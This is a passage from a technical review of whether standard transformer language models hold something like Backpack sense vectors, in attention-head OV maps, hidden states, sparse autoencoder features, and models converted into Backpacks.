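The score would be hard to interpret without comparisons. Embeddings from an untrained transformer would show what the method achieves by chance, and GloVe vectors would show whether the transformer contains anything beyond what older word vectors already capture. The Backpack's own embeddings are also worth testing, because its sense vectors depend on them non-linearly and a linear map may do badly even there. If the transformer's embeddings did almost as well as the Backpack's own, this would be good evidence that the two models learn similar information about individual words. If both did badly, the test would be weak evidence about the transformer.

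Even a high score would show only that the sense vectors can be read linearly from the embeddings. For an embedding to be the sum of its sense vectors, the matrices $M_\ell$ would also have to add up to the identity matrix, at least approximately and on those embeddings. A high score also would not show that the transformer uses the information. Each $M_\ell$ has the same form as the OV map of a first-layer attention head, but the researcher would have fitted it to a Backpack, and the transformer might have no head that does anything similar.

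## Reading sense vectors out of a trained transformer's attention weights

The OV maps of a trained transformer have the same form as $M_\ell$ but need no fitting to a Backpack. Applying them to the input embeddings gives each token a fixed set of vectors. The weights claim holds if these vectors resemble sense vectors and the model's predictions depend on them.

### Why one attention layer is a Backpack

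Consider a model with one attention layer, no feed-forward layer and no normalization. At position $i$, head $h$ writes

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, e_{x_j}$$

where $e_{x_j}$ is the input embedding of the token at position $j$. The product $W^h_O W^h_V e_{x_j}$ depends only on the token, so we can call it $C(x_j)_h$. If $u_w$ is the output matrix's column for the word $w$, the heads together add

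$$\sum_{j \le i}\sum_{h} \alpha^h_{ij}\,\big(u_w \cdot C(x_j)_h\big)$$

to the logit of $w$. This is the Backpack's formula with one sense number per head. As in a Backpack, the weights are positive and sum to one for each sense number.

The layer also adds its input to its output, so the current token's embedding reaches the output matrix unchanged. This counts as one more sense vector, with a weight of 1 on the current token and 0 on all others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this the direct path in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It can only help predict the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". A layer with 12 heads therefore gives each token 13 sense vectors.

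Elhage and colleagues trained small models of this kind and computed, for each head, how strongly each token favours every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each head has a table of about 2.5 billion scores. The row for "bank" is the same kind of list that one gets by reading a Backpack's sense vector. One head's row for "Israel" gives a high score to "nes", which helps predict "Knesset" when the current token is "K". But 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, meaning that a token raised its own logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. Most of the sense vectors for "bank" in such a model would favour "bank" itself. Backpack senses are more varied, though the sense index for relatedness does something similar.

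The tables also show a limitation that Backpacks share. If one head helps to predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. This is because the head's vector for "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, and choosing "in" or "at" can change only that vector's weight. A model needs separate heads to avoid the error, just as a Backpack needs separate sense vectors.

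An OV map is more restricted than a Backpack's sense network because it is linear and compresses the embedding to a few numbers (64 in GPT-2 Small). Linearity also connects the claim about weights to the claim about embeddings. If the embedding of "bank" is the sum of a money part and a river part, a head's vector for "bank" is the sum of its OV map's outputs for those two parts. The head then separates the two meanings only if its map sends one of the parts to nearly zero.

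### Paths through several layers

In a model with two attention layers, the second layer reads hidden states that already depend on the context. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by running the model on a text and recording the attention weights. With these weights held fixed, both layers are linear, and one can multiply them out:

$$\Big(1 + \sum_{h} h\Big)\Big(1 + \sum_{g} g\Big) = 1 + \sum_{g} g + \sum_{h} h + \sum_{h,g} hg$$

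Here $g$ stands for a head in the first layer, $h$ for a head in the second, and 1 for skipping a layer. Each term on the right is a path from a token to the output. With 12 heads per layer, there are $1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 13^2 = 169$ paths. The path through $g$ and then $h$ has the sense vector $W^h_O W^h_V W^g_O W^g_V e_x$, which again depends only on the token.

The weight of a path through $g$ and then $h$ is the product of their two attention weights, summed over the positions in between. In the text "The river bank was", suppose $g$ puts a weight of 0.8 on "river" at "bank", and $h$ puts a weight of 0.5 on "bank" at "was". The position of "bank" then contributes 0.4 to the path's weight on the vector for "river" at "was". The weights on each path sum to one over the words of the text, so a two-layer model of this kind is a Backpack with 169 sense vectors per token.

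$L$ layers of $H$ heads give $(H+1)^L$ paths. A model with 14 layers of eight heads has $9^{14}$, or about 23 trillion. If its vectors have 512 entries, nearly all of the corresponding sense vectors are linear combinations of others. The equivalence with a Backpack still holds, but nobody could inspect so many vectors or learn much from their existence about how the model represents words.

The equivalence would be more useful if the long paths hardly mattered. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a small two-layer model by limiting the number of heads a path could pass through and measuring the increase in loss. Paths through two heads had only a small effect. Without them, the model would have 25 sense vectors per token, which is much closer to the Backpack's 16. But Elhage and colleagues suspect that these paths matter more in larger models, which have far more of them.

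The second layer helped mainly through induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. They locate that following word using information that a first-layer head wrote. In Backpack terms, this information changes the weights but not the sense vectors.

It also makes edits less predictable than in a Backpack, whose contextualization network never receives the sense vectors. In a two-layer transformer, changing what a first-layer head writes for "bank" also changes the hidden states that the second layer uses to compute its attention weights. The sum over paths is exact for text the model has already processed, but it gives the exact effect of an edit only for heads in the last layer.

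### Normalization and feed-forward layers

Normalization of hidden states in standard transformers is another, fairly minor problem. It divides a vector by a number that depends on the context, but the number is the same for all parts of the vector, so one can treat it as part of the weights. The weights then no longer sum to one. An edit would also change this number, so the edit's effect would not be exactly predictable even in the last layer.

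Feed-forward layers are a much more serious problem. Such a layer receives the embedding of "bank" plus whatever the attention heads have brought from "river". Because the layer is non-linear, one cannot in general divide its output into a contribution from each word. In the original transformer design, one could record which values the layer sets to zero in a given text and treat the layer as linear for that text. But each token's sense vectors would then change with the text instead of staying fixed.

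Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues think one can understand less than a third of a model without accounting for these layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

### A comparison with learned senses

Skianis and colleagues extracted sense vectors from the 14-layer, 70-million-parameter transformer they had compared with their Backpacks. They multiplied each token's input embedding by the OV map of each of the transformer's 112 heads, and did the same for the 64 heads of a Backpack's contextualization network. When they checked the formula on a real attention layer, it reproduced the layer's output with a relative error of $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

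The table shows how well the best vector of each kind matches human ratings of word similarity and relatedness. The learned senses come from the differential Backpack, which allows negative weights.

| Source of the vectors | Vectors per word | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV maps, standard transformer | 112 | 0.322 | 0.179 | 0.493 | 0.475 |
| OV maps, contextualization network | 64 | 0.365 | 0.249 | 0.559 | 0.552 |
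| Learned senses, Backpack | 16 | 0.441 | 0.337 | 0.726 | 0.731 |

The learned senses score higher than the OV maps on all four sets, even though choosing the best of 112 vectors gives a larger advantage than choosing the best of 16. The OV maps may not improve on the embeddings they start from. The best of the 112 maps scores below the Backpacks' input embeddings on SimLex-999 (0.37) and only slightly above them on WordSim-353 (0.42 to 0.45). This comparison is rough because the standard transformer has different embeddings.

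The scores don't measure how much a model uses these vectors in its predictions. In a Backpack, the contextualization network's heads can affect only the weights in the sum that predicts the next word. Yet their vectors score higher than those from the standard transformer, whose heads do add vectors that feed into the output. A random matrix that shrinks embeddings to 64 numbers would also preserve much of the similarity between them. Skianis and colleagues don't report scores for such a matrix, so it is unclear whether training the heads affected the results.

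Skianis and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the transformer's output from its OV maps alone, which left a relative error of 0.85. If this compares the lengths of vectors, the difference between the reconstruction and the output is 85% as long as the output. They conclude that most of a transformer lies outside the Backpack form.

Given the feed-forward layers, a large part certainly does, but the exact figure is hard to interpret. If the reconstruction covers only paths through a single head, as the extracted senses do, longer paths count as errors even though they also have the form of a Backpack. The length of an error vector also doesn't show how much the error affects the logits. Measuring the model's perplexity when it predicts from the reconstructed output would be more informative.

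This is one study of a small model, and it treats every head as if it read the raw embeddings, which is correct only in the first layer (leaving aside positions and normalization). A head in the tenth layer may never write the vector extracted from it for "bank". One remedy, which Skianis and colleagues didn't try, is to pass the embedding through the model's first feed-forward layer before applying the OV map. Gould and colleagues did this in a study of a single relation. The result still depends only on the token, and it is closer to a Backpack's sense vectors, which also come from a feed-forward network applied to the embedding.

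### Relations in the heads of larger models

Evidence from larger models is more favourable to the weights claim. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, examined the OV maps of six models, including GPT-2 xl and Llama-3.1 70B. Like Skianis and colleagues, they started from the raw embeddings, but they looked at which words get the highest scores from a head's vectors. To see whether a head maps countries to capitals, for example, they checked how often the capital was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for the country (the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary). They counted a head as implementing a relation if it succeeded for at least 15% of the word pairs, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialized heads.

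They tested 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to antonym and English to French, and found heads for relations of every type in all the models. To check these results against what the heads do when the models run, they used prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked for "London" among the tokens each head's output favoured most. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measures across heads was 0.85 for capitals, 0.86 for antonyms and 0.69 for synonyms. It was lower for some other relations, including the location of a work (0.45) and a word's last letter (0.36).

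Elhelo and Geva also removed up to 150 heads with the highest scores for a relation and measured the model's accuracy on questions that require that relation. The table shows some of their results for Pythia 12B. The last column gives accuracy on tasks that involve other relations, before and after removal.

| Relation | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Relation heads removed | Other tasks |
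|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Comparative of an adjective | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| Language of a country | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Broader class of an object | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| Pronoun for a noun | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.90 → 0.88 |

Removing a relation's heads has a large effect that is mostly specific to that relation, although removing the heads for comparatives also harms other tasks. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in the comparison conditions.

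This is good evidence that OV maps contain fixed relations between words and that the heads with these maps matter for predictions. It is weaker evidence for fixed sense vectors, because removing a head also removes any part of its output that depends on context. A better test would replace each head's output with the weighted sum of its fixed vectors, one for each token in the text. If the model could still name capitals, the fixed vectors would be enough for that task.

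There is some reason to doubt that they would be. Elhelo and Geva also repeated the comparison with subjects whose names span several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the OV maps' predictions were at least about as accurate as for single tokens. A head can therefore find the capital of a country whose name has no embedding of its own. The OV map is fixed, but earlier layers must have combined the tokens into a vector it can act on.

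The relation heads are also mostly in the middle and upper layers. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o could describe a pattern in the strongest mappings for 60% to 96% of the heads in those layers, but for only 20% to 60% of the heads in the early and last layers. The fixed vectors are therefore hard to interpret in the first layer, where they are most accurate, and become easier to interpret in layers where the heads' inputs are no longer raw embeddings. Early heads may still do something systematic, such as writing information for later layers to use, which a comparison of their vectors with the output vocabulary could easily miss.

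### Meaning and spelling

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, applied OV maps to hidden states instead of embeddings. Earlier work on Llama-2-7b had identified concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, and token heads, which copy its exact form. Feucht and colleagues summed the OV maps of the top 80 heads of each kind and used the two resulting matrices to transform the hidden states of words.

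They tested the transformed vectors on analogies such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing". With the matrix from the concept heads, the nearest word was the correct one in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for untransformed hidden states. The matrix from the token heads worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding". Using all the heads together was less effective for most tasks, so the improvement must come from choosing particular heads. (The nearest word only had to be the best among the words in the task, which is much easier than searching the whole vocabulary.)

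Different groups of heads select different aspects of a word, much as a Backpack's sense indices do. But these vectors were not fixed, because the input was a hidden state that the model computed from a phrase such as "She travelled to Athens".

Feucht and colleagues also ran the model on each word alone, which gives each word one fixed vector that includes the effect of the early feed-forward layers. This worked slightly better for the capitals of common countries but much worse for currencies. They suggest that a word like "real" is hard to recognize as a currency without context, which the phrase "You will have to pay in" provided in the main experiment. A fixed vector for an ambiguous word may therefore not represent the right meaning strongly enough, even when the heads have suitable maps.

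### Linear maps from a subject to an answer

A relation may also depend on many heads and feed-forward layers at once. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Hernandez and colleagues, approximates all of this computation with a single linear map plus a constant:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the end of the subject, such as "France", and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. $W$ measures how small changes in $s$ affect $o$, averaged over several example subjects. The number $\beta$ strengthens the part that depends on the subject. The approximation counts as faithful for a subject if it gives the same top word as the full model.

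The method worked for most relations but not all. GPT-J correctly predicted the heads of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched those predictions more than 6% of the time. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar range in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they used for scoring.

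Rohweder and colleagues then asked whether the differences come from the relations or from the subjects. For each type of subject, such as countries, people or companies, they built a similar linear map from neutral prompts like "France is known for". These maps contain no information about any particular relation. They measured how highly the maps ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how faithful the relation's own linear map was. They conclude that an answer is linearly decodable largely because the subject's hidden state already contains it prominently.

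Rohweder and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which feed-forward layers add many facts to the hidden state at a subject, based mostly on the subject's name rather than the words before it. This would be quite similar to a Backpack's sense network, which also looks up a word's associations without using the context. The closest counterpart to sense vectors in a standard transformer might therefore be the output of the early feed-forward layers, from which later heads select information. A search that applies OV maps to raw embeddings would miss this output.

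This evidence comes from named entities. Rohweder and colleagues left out relations between ordinary words because their prompt doesn't suit such relations. A name like "France" also has much the same associations in most texts, whereas the associations a model should add for "bank" depend on the context.

The linear maps may not be a stable part of the model either. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested linearity with a trained probe because they consider the averaging method crude. They found that linearity varies between models and layers, and that rephrasing the relation affects it to different degrees.

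### Heads and sense indices

Some of the relations that Elhelo and Geva found resemble the roles of the Backpack's sense indices:

| Backpack index | Example | Similar relation in attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3, next word piece | "pizza": cutter | Word to compound ("hot": hotdog); completing a fragment ("inhib": inhibition) |
| 7, associations of names | "Apple": Siri | Country to capital; country to language |
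| 10, gendered pronouns | "nurse": She | Noun to pronoun |
| 12, relatedness | "quickly": fast | Word to synonym; copying |

None of the 20 relations corresponds to index 14, which gives the objects of verbs. Many heads implement more than one relation, as index 10 does when it gives "She" for "nurse" but "settled" for "science". In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads with an identified relation implemented relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Depending on the model, between 20% and 36% of such heads suppressed the related word instead of favouring it.

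The Backpack's roles are broader than most of the relations Elhelo and Geva looked for. Index 7, for example, connects "Apple" with its products and "Obama" with family members. But in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found evidence that relations in standard transformers can be broad too. They took linear maps of the kind Hernandez and colleagues introduced and applied each one to the subjects of other relations. The maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food extracted the same general property, the country that something belongs to.

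These similarities are suggestive, but Elhelo and Geva chose their relations in advance, and people labeled the sense indices after looking at word lists. A more objective comparison would use the Backpack and the 124-million-parameter transformer that Hewitt and colleagues trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. For each sense index and each attention head, one could compute the score each token gives every other token, then look for sense indices and heads whose scores are similar. Doing the same with an untrained transformer would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

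The same scores could also show whether heads separate the meanings of ambiguous words, which none of these studies tested. For "bank", a synonym head might give high scores to "lender", "shore" or both. If most heads mixed the two meanings, they would resemble the softmax Backpack's senses of "rock". If some heads consistently gave higher scores to words about money and others to words about rivers, the OV maps would divide the word by meaning. One could then check whether each head attends more to "bank" when the context fits that head's meaning.

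## Word-sense information in a transformer's hidden states

An attention head's OV map gives "bank" the same vector in every text, but the hidden state at "bank" changes with the words before it. The hidden-state claim, that this state reflects the word's meaning in context, is the easiest of the three to believe. It is less obvious how clearly the meanings separate, in which layers, and whether the model uses one of a few stored vectors or computes a new one for each context.

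### Classifying labelled occurrences

The most direct method uses word occurrences that people have labelled by meaning, usually from SemCor, a collection of English texts annotated with WordNet senses. A nearest-neighbour classifier can average the hidden states for the river uses of "bank" and for the money uses separately, then give a new occurrence the label of the closer average. Like a linear probe, this tests whether the meanings occupy different regions, but uses with the same meaning can still be far apart.

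Most older studies probed models like BERT, which use the text on both sides of a word. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from linear probes at every layer of two versions of Gemma-12B, which processes text only from left to right. The probes classified words into the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered later, but the late layers did no better than the early ones. The paper attributes this to later layers representing the meaning of the whole text more than the meaning of a single word.

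Early layers do surprisingly well, given how little context they have incorporated. This may be partly because a probe can score well from the word's identity alone, which is easy to recover from early hidden states because they are close to the input embedding. If 90% of the occurrences of "bank" refer to financial institutions, a probe that always gives "bank" this label will be right 90% of the time. A better measure of disambiguation would be how much a probe improves on always guessing a word's most frequent sense.

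### Same meaning against different meanings

Comparing uses of the same word avoids this problem. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, used homonyms, words with two unrelated meanings. GPT-4o wrote ten English sentences for each meaning, and linguists checked most of them. The researchers defined the similarity of two hidden states as 90 minus the angle between them in degrees, and computed

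$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}})$$

Here $S_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between uses with the same meaning, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ is the average between uses with different meanings. The two $B$ terms are the similarities of randomly chosen words from the same sentences, which correct for all hidden states tending to point in similar directions. For example, if two river uses of "bank" are 40 degrees apart, a river use and a money use are 57 degrees apart, and the baselines are equal, the score is 17.

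The table shows the best layer for some of the 21 models.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 15 of 24 | 20.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 434M | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |

All these models place uses with the same meaning closer together, which supports the hidden-state claim. The layer where this separation peaks varies between models, from the first third of the Llama models to the very end of GPT-2 XL. It can also vary within one model. For Chinese homonyms, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest at layer 24, with a score of only 6.7.

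BERT-large and DeBERTa, which read in both directions, do better than much larger left-to-right models. Some of their advantage probably comes from clues that follow the word, which a left-to-right model can't use at that position.

Grammar also accounts for some of the separation, because a model can distinguish the noun "fly" from the verb "fly" by part of speech without representing much about what either means. Scores were almost always higher for such noun-verb homonyms than for homonyms whose meanings share a part of speech. The paper's conclusion states the opposite, apparently by mistake.

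### From distances to predictions

The model might not use a difference between the hidden states at "bank." Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, therefore used activation patching as well as measuring the cosine distance between an ambiguous word's hidden states in two sentences. They swapped these states one layer at a time and counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence that supplied the new state.

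The table gives their results for homonyms, with swaps in one direction. Results in the other direction were similar. The distances are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

| Model | Distance in early, middle and late layers | Matching words after a swap in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
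| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

The cosine distance is largest in the middle layers and then shrinks, while swaps increasingly affect the prediction. Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers preserve the distinction in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. One reason could be that cosine distance ignores vector length. If two hidden states double in length, the cosine distance between them stays the same, but without normalization the differences between their logits double.

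Swaps in the middle layers are the most informative. At the last layer, the next-word prediction depends only on the vector at that position, so swapping the vector necessarily swaps the prediction. In the middle layers, later attention heads can still use information from the original sentence, yet about two thirds to four fifths of the most likely next words match those predicted for the other sentence. The vector at the word therefore contains much of what determines the next word. As with any such swap, some of that information may come from the preceding words rather than the word's meaning.

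Scott and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by comparing homonyms with control words, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of the Llama model, the two uses of a homonym were 0.55 apart, compared with 0.22 for the control words. Word order and grammatical role therefore don't fully explain the distance. But the homonym sentences also differ in topic, whereas the two cat sentences contain the same words. Two sentences about different financial banks would be a better control.

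Some of their example sentences also put the clue after the ambiguous word, so it cannot affect a left-to-right model's hidden states at that word. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical through "bank", so the hidden states at "bank" must be identical too. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, which should have removed such cases if they compared predictions at the ambiguous word.

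The models also reached similar separation in different ways. When Scott and colleagues set the activations of a single early layer to zero in GPT-2 and Qwen, almost all the later separation disappeared. In Llama, the distances fell by less than 15% whichever layer they chose. They could not explain the difference.

### Words made of several tokens

When the tokenizer splits a word, the model has to combine the pieces before it can represent the word's meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) proposes that language models have an inner lexicon of whole words, including some that are not in the tokenizer's vocabulary. On this account, early layers combine the pieces into a representation of the word at its last token.

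*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) looks for such entries by detecting where information about individual tokens fades, a side effect of the model combining them. Its list of high-scoring sequences includes "reticulum" and "hydroxyl", but also the phrase "all that apply" and fragments of computer code. If these are all vocabulary items, the inner lexicon contains familiar sequences in general, not just dictionary words.

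An inner lexicon would be a natural place for a standard transformer to store something like sense vectors. The idea fits earlier evidence that early feed-forward layers add facts about a named subject, and that attention heads can find the capital of a country whose name spans several tokens. But an entry for "reticulum" doesn't imply a separate entry for each of its meanings. The model could retrieve a single vector for the whole word, with any disambiguation happening in later layers.

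### Clustering without labels

In a labelled test, the labels specify which distinctions the classifier should find. Clustering a word's hidden states, a form of word sense induction, uses no labels, and the algorithm usually has to determine the number of groups too. If the groups matched a dictionary's senses, those senses would be a prominent part of the hidden states' structure and not just something a probe can be trained to find.

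So far the groups match the senses poorly. In *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026) randomly sampled nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor and kept their natural frequencies. The words average about 1.9 senses, and many have only one. The paper measures the match with B-cubed F, which uses a precision and a recall for each occurrence of a word. Precision is the share of the occurrence's group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of all occurrences with that sense that are in the group. The final score combines the average precision and the average recall.

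The table shows results on the development set of about 15,300 occurrences. PolyLM is a language model that learns a fixed number of sense vectors per word and gives each one a probability in context. For the last three rows, the researchers prompted the models to sort the sentences.

| Method | B-cubed F |
|---|---|
| One group per word | 73.6 |
| PolyLM, large | 73.0 |
| Clustering BERT-large hidden states | 71.1 |
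| The same, with up to 150 extra examples per word | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 59.7 |

No unsupervised method beats putting all occurrences of a word in one group. On the test set, the best unsupervised method scored 74.0, compared with 74.4 for one group per word. Verbs, which have the most senses, are a partial exception. On the development set, clustering BERT-large's hidden states scored 65.8 for verbs, compared with 65.7 for one group per word.

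The one-group rule does well partly because most words have a dominant sense and the measure penalizes unnecessary splits. Suppose "bank" occurs ten times, nine times for an institution and once for a riverbank. Putting all ten in one group gives perfect recall and a precision of 0.82, for a score of 0.90. A program that correctly separates the riverbank use but also splits the institutions into groups of five and four has perfect precision, but its recall drops to 0.56 and its score to 0.71.

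Despite these results, hidden states contain at least some of the distinctions between word senses, but they don't seem to indicate which of them a lexicographer would count as separate senses. When Mosolova and colleagues used Wiktionary to fine-tune BERT, supply grouped examples and set the number of groups, the test score rose to 76.0. Taking the number of groups from Wiktionary also worked consistently better than estimating it from the hidden states.

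Like Backpacks, PolyLM is designed to have several fixed vectors per word. It did not score much better than clusters of BERT's hidden states at matching WordNet's sense divisions.

Mosolova and colleagues did not cluster the hidden states of left-to-right models. Such models separated homonyms less well than BERT-large in Ma and colleagues' tests, so they seem unlikely to do much better in a clustering test, but this is a guess. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) uses the topic of the text as a substitute for sense labels. This makes large tests easier to run, but it can't show whether a model separates two meanings that occur in the same kind of text.

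### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders provide a third way to look for meanings. An autoencoder has a list of vectors, called features, that all words share. If one feature is active for river uses of "bank" and another for money uses, the autoencoder has separated the meanings without labels. This comes closer to fixed sense vectors than a probe does, because the features don't change with the context.

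Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this on 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, and in half of the pairs it has the same meaning in both. The researchers checked whether the most active feature at that word was the same in both sentences. Ideally, it would be the same only when the word's meaning was the same.

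Some examples look promising when the top feature for a word is read in the same way as a Backpack's sense vector. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the top feature favours "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, it favours "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top feature favours "oons", which would complete "balloons".

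The overall results for publicly available autoencoders are weak. The third column can be calculated from the other two, because each kind of pair makes up half of the test.

| Model and layer | Same top feature when meanings match | Same top feature when meanings differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M, layer 4 | 72% | 70% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 74% | 70% | 52% |

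In Pythia and Gemma, the top feature changes about as often when the meaning stays the same as when it differs, and accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-2 does better, but most pairs with different meanings still have the same top feature. That feature may often represent the word itself.

A less active feature could still distinguish the meanings, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the most active one is a limitation. The test is evidence against the idea that each meaning has one dominant feature, but a combination of features could separate the meanings.

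Minegishi and colleagues also conclude that deeper layers and attention contribute to distinguishing meanings. They base this on specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Their own calculation shows that an autoencoder with randomly active features would have a specificity of almost 100%, because the same feature would rarely come out on top twice, even for the same meaning. The attention output they tested had high specificity but did worse than the other parts of the layer on a measure that also counts same-meaning pairs, so its features may simply vary more from sentence to sentence.

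### Selection or computation

Good separation in hidden states shows that a model computes something about a word's meaning from its context, but not that the model stores a fixed set of vectors for the word and selects from it. A score of 17 on Ma and colleagues' measure could come from same-meaning uses 5 degrees apart and different-meaning uses 22 degrees apart, which would look a lot like two fixed points. It could also come from angles of 40 and 57 degrees, where each meaning covers a wide range of vectors.

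Human judgements of relatedness don't settle this either. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) tests how well the cosine distance between two uses of a word, such as "lamb", predicts people's ratings of how related the uses are. No model's distances matched the ratings more closely than people's ratings matched each other. If the distances do follow the ratings, either continuous variation or an inventory of senses could explain it. An inventory could produce graded distances if the stored vectors for "lamb" as an animal and as a meat were closer together than those for the two kinds of "bank".

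To test for selection directly, one could try to write the hidden state at "bank" in context $c$ as

$$h(\text{bank}, c) \approx r(c) + \sum_{s=1}^{K} p_s(c)\, m_s$$

The vectors $m_1, \dots, m_K$ are fixed for "bank", and the weights $p_s(c)$ are positive and sum to one. The term $r(c)$ is the part of the hidden state that the context contributes regardless of the word. One could estimate it roughly by replacing "bank" with many other nouns and averaging their hidden states. If a small $K$ gives a good approximation on new texts, the model behaves as if it selects from a fixed set of vectors. If the error keeps falling as $K$ grows, the model probably computes a somewhat different vector for each context.

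Ordinary texts about rivers differ from those about money in many ways, so the hidden states would form two clusters even if the model computed them continuously. The test therefore needs intermediate cases, such as "He took his fishing rod and his chequebook and walked to the bank". As the evidence shifts from fishing to money, the hidden state might jump from one fixed point to another, which would suggest a choice between stored vectors. If it moved along a straight line between the points, that would suggest a weighted mixture, as in a Backpack. If it moved in new directions that depended on the details of the sentence, a short list of vectors would not describe it well.

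Words with one meaning would be a useful control. If "pizza" needed as many fixed vectors as "bank", the vectors would represent something other than dictionary senses, as many of a Backpack's sense vectors do. The experiment should also replace the hidden states with their approximations and measure how much the model's predictions worsen, since even a small approximation error could remove information the model uses.

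Another test would give "bank" a new meaning, for example by starting the text with "In this story, a bank is a kind of hat". If the hidden state at later uses of "bank" fell outside the range of the fitted vectors, and swapping it into another text made words about hats more likely, then the model would have computed a meaning that no inventory for "bank" could have contained. It might still use stored vectors for the familiar meanings.

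A Backpack's sense vectors depend on the token alone. A successful fit in a middle layer of a transformer would not show that the fitted vectors do too, because the model may be building the same few vectors from the context each time. To rule this out, one would have to check whether the early layers already produce these vectors, or parts from which a fixed map could recover them, when the input is just "bank".

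## Converting a trained transformer into a Backpack, or adding senses to it

One can add sense vectors to a trained transformer instead of searching for them in it. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried this in two ways. They first rebuilt a standard transformer as a Backpack, so that every prediction had to go through sense vectors, and the predictions became much worse. They then left the transformer as it was and trained a Backpack-like module beside it, which gave them induced senses they could read and edit without harming the predictions. Neither result shows whether standard transformers already have anything like sense vectors.

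### Rebuilding SmolLM2 as a Backpack

SmolLM2-360M is a standard transformer for English text. Cruz and Aji used its layers as a contextualization network and added a sense network.

The converted models were trained in three ways. Continued training is ordinary next-word prediction. Distillation also trains the converted model to match the original model's output. Frozen distillation does the same but trains only the new parts, leaving the original layers and output matrix unchanged. The table gives each model's perplexity on English sentences from FLORES, a translation benchmark, and the share of factual fill-in questions it answered correctly on the LAMA test.

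| Model | Perplexity | Facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2-360M | 25.1 | 31.6 |
| Backpack, continued training | 356.9 | 7.0 |
| Backpack, distillation | 196.3 | 4.2 |
| Backpack, frozen distillation, 32 senses | 236.9 | 12.5 |
| Backpack, frozen distillation, 8 senses | 826.0 | 5.2 |

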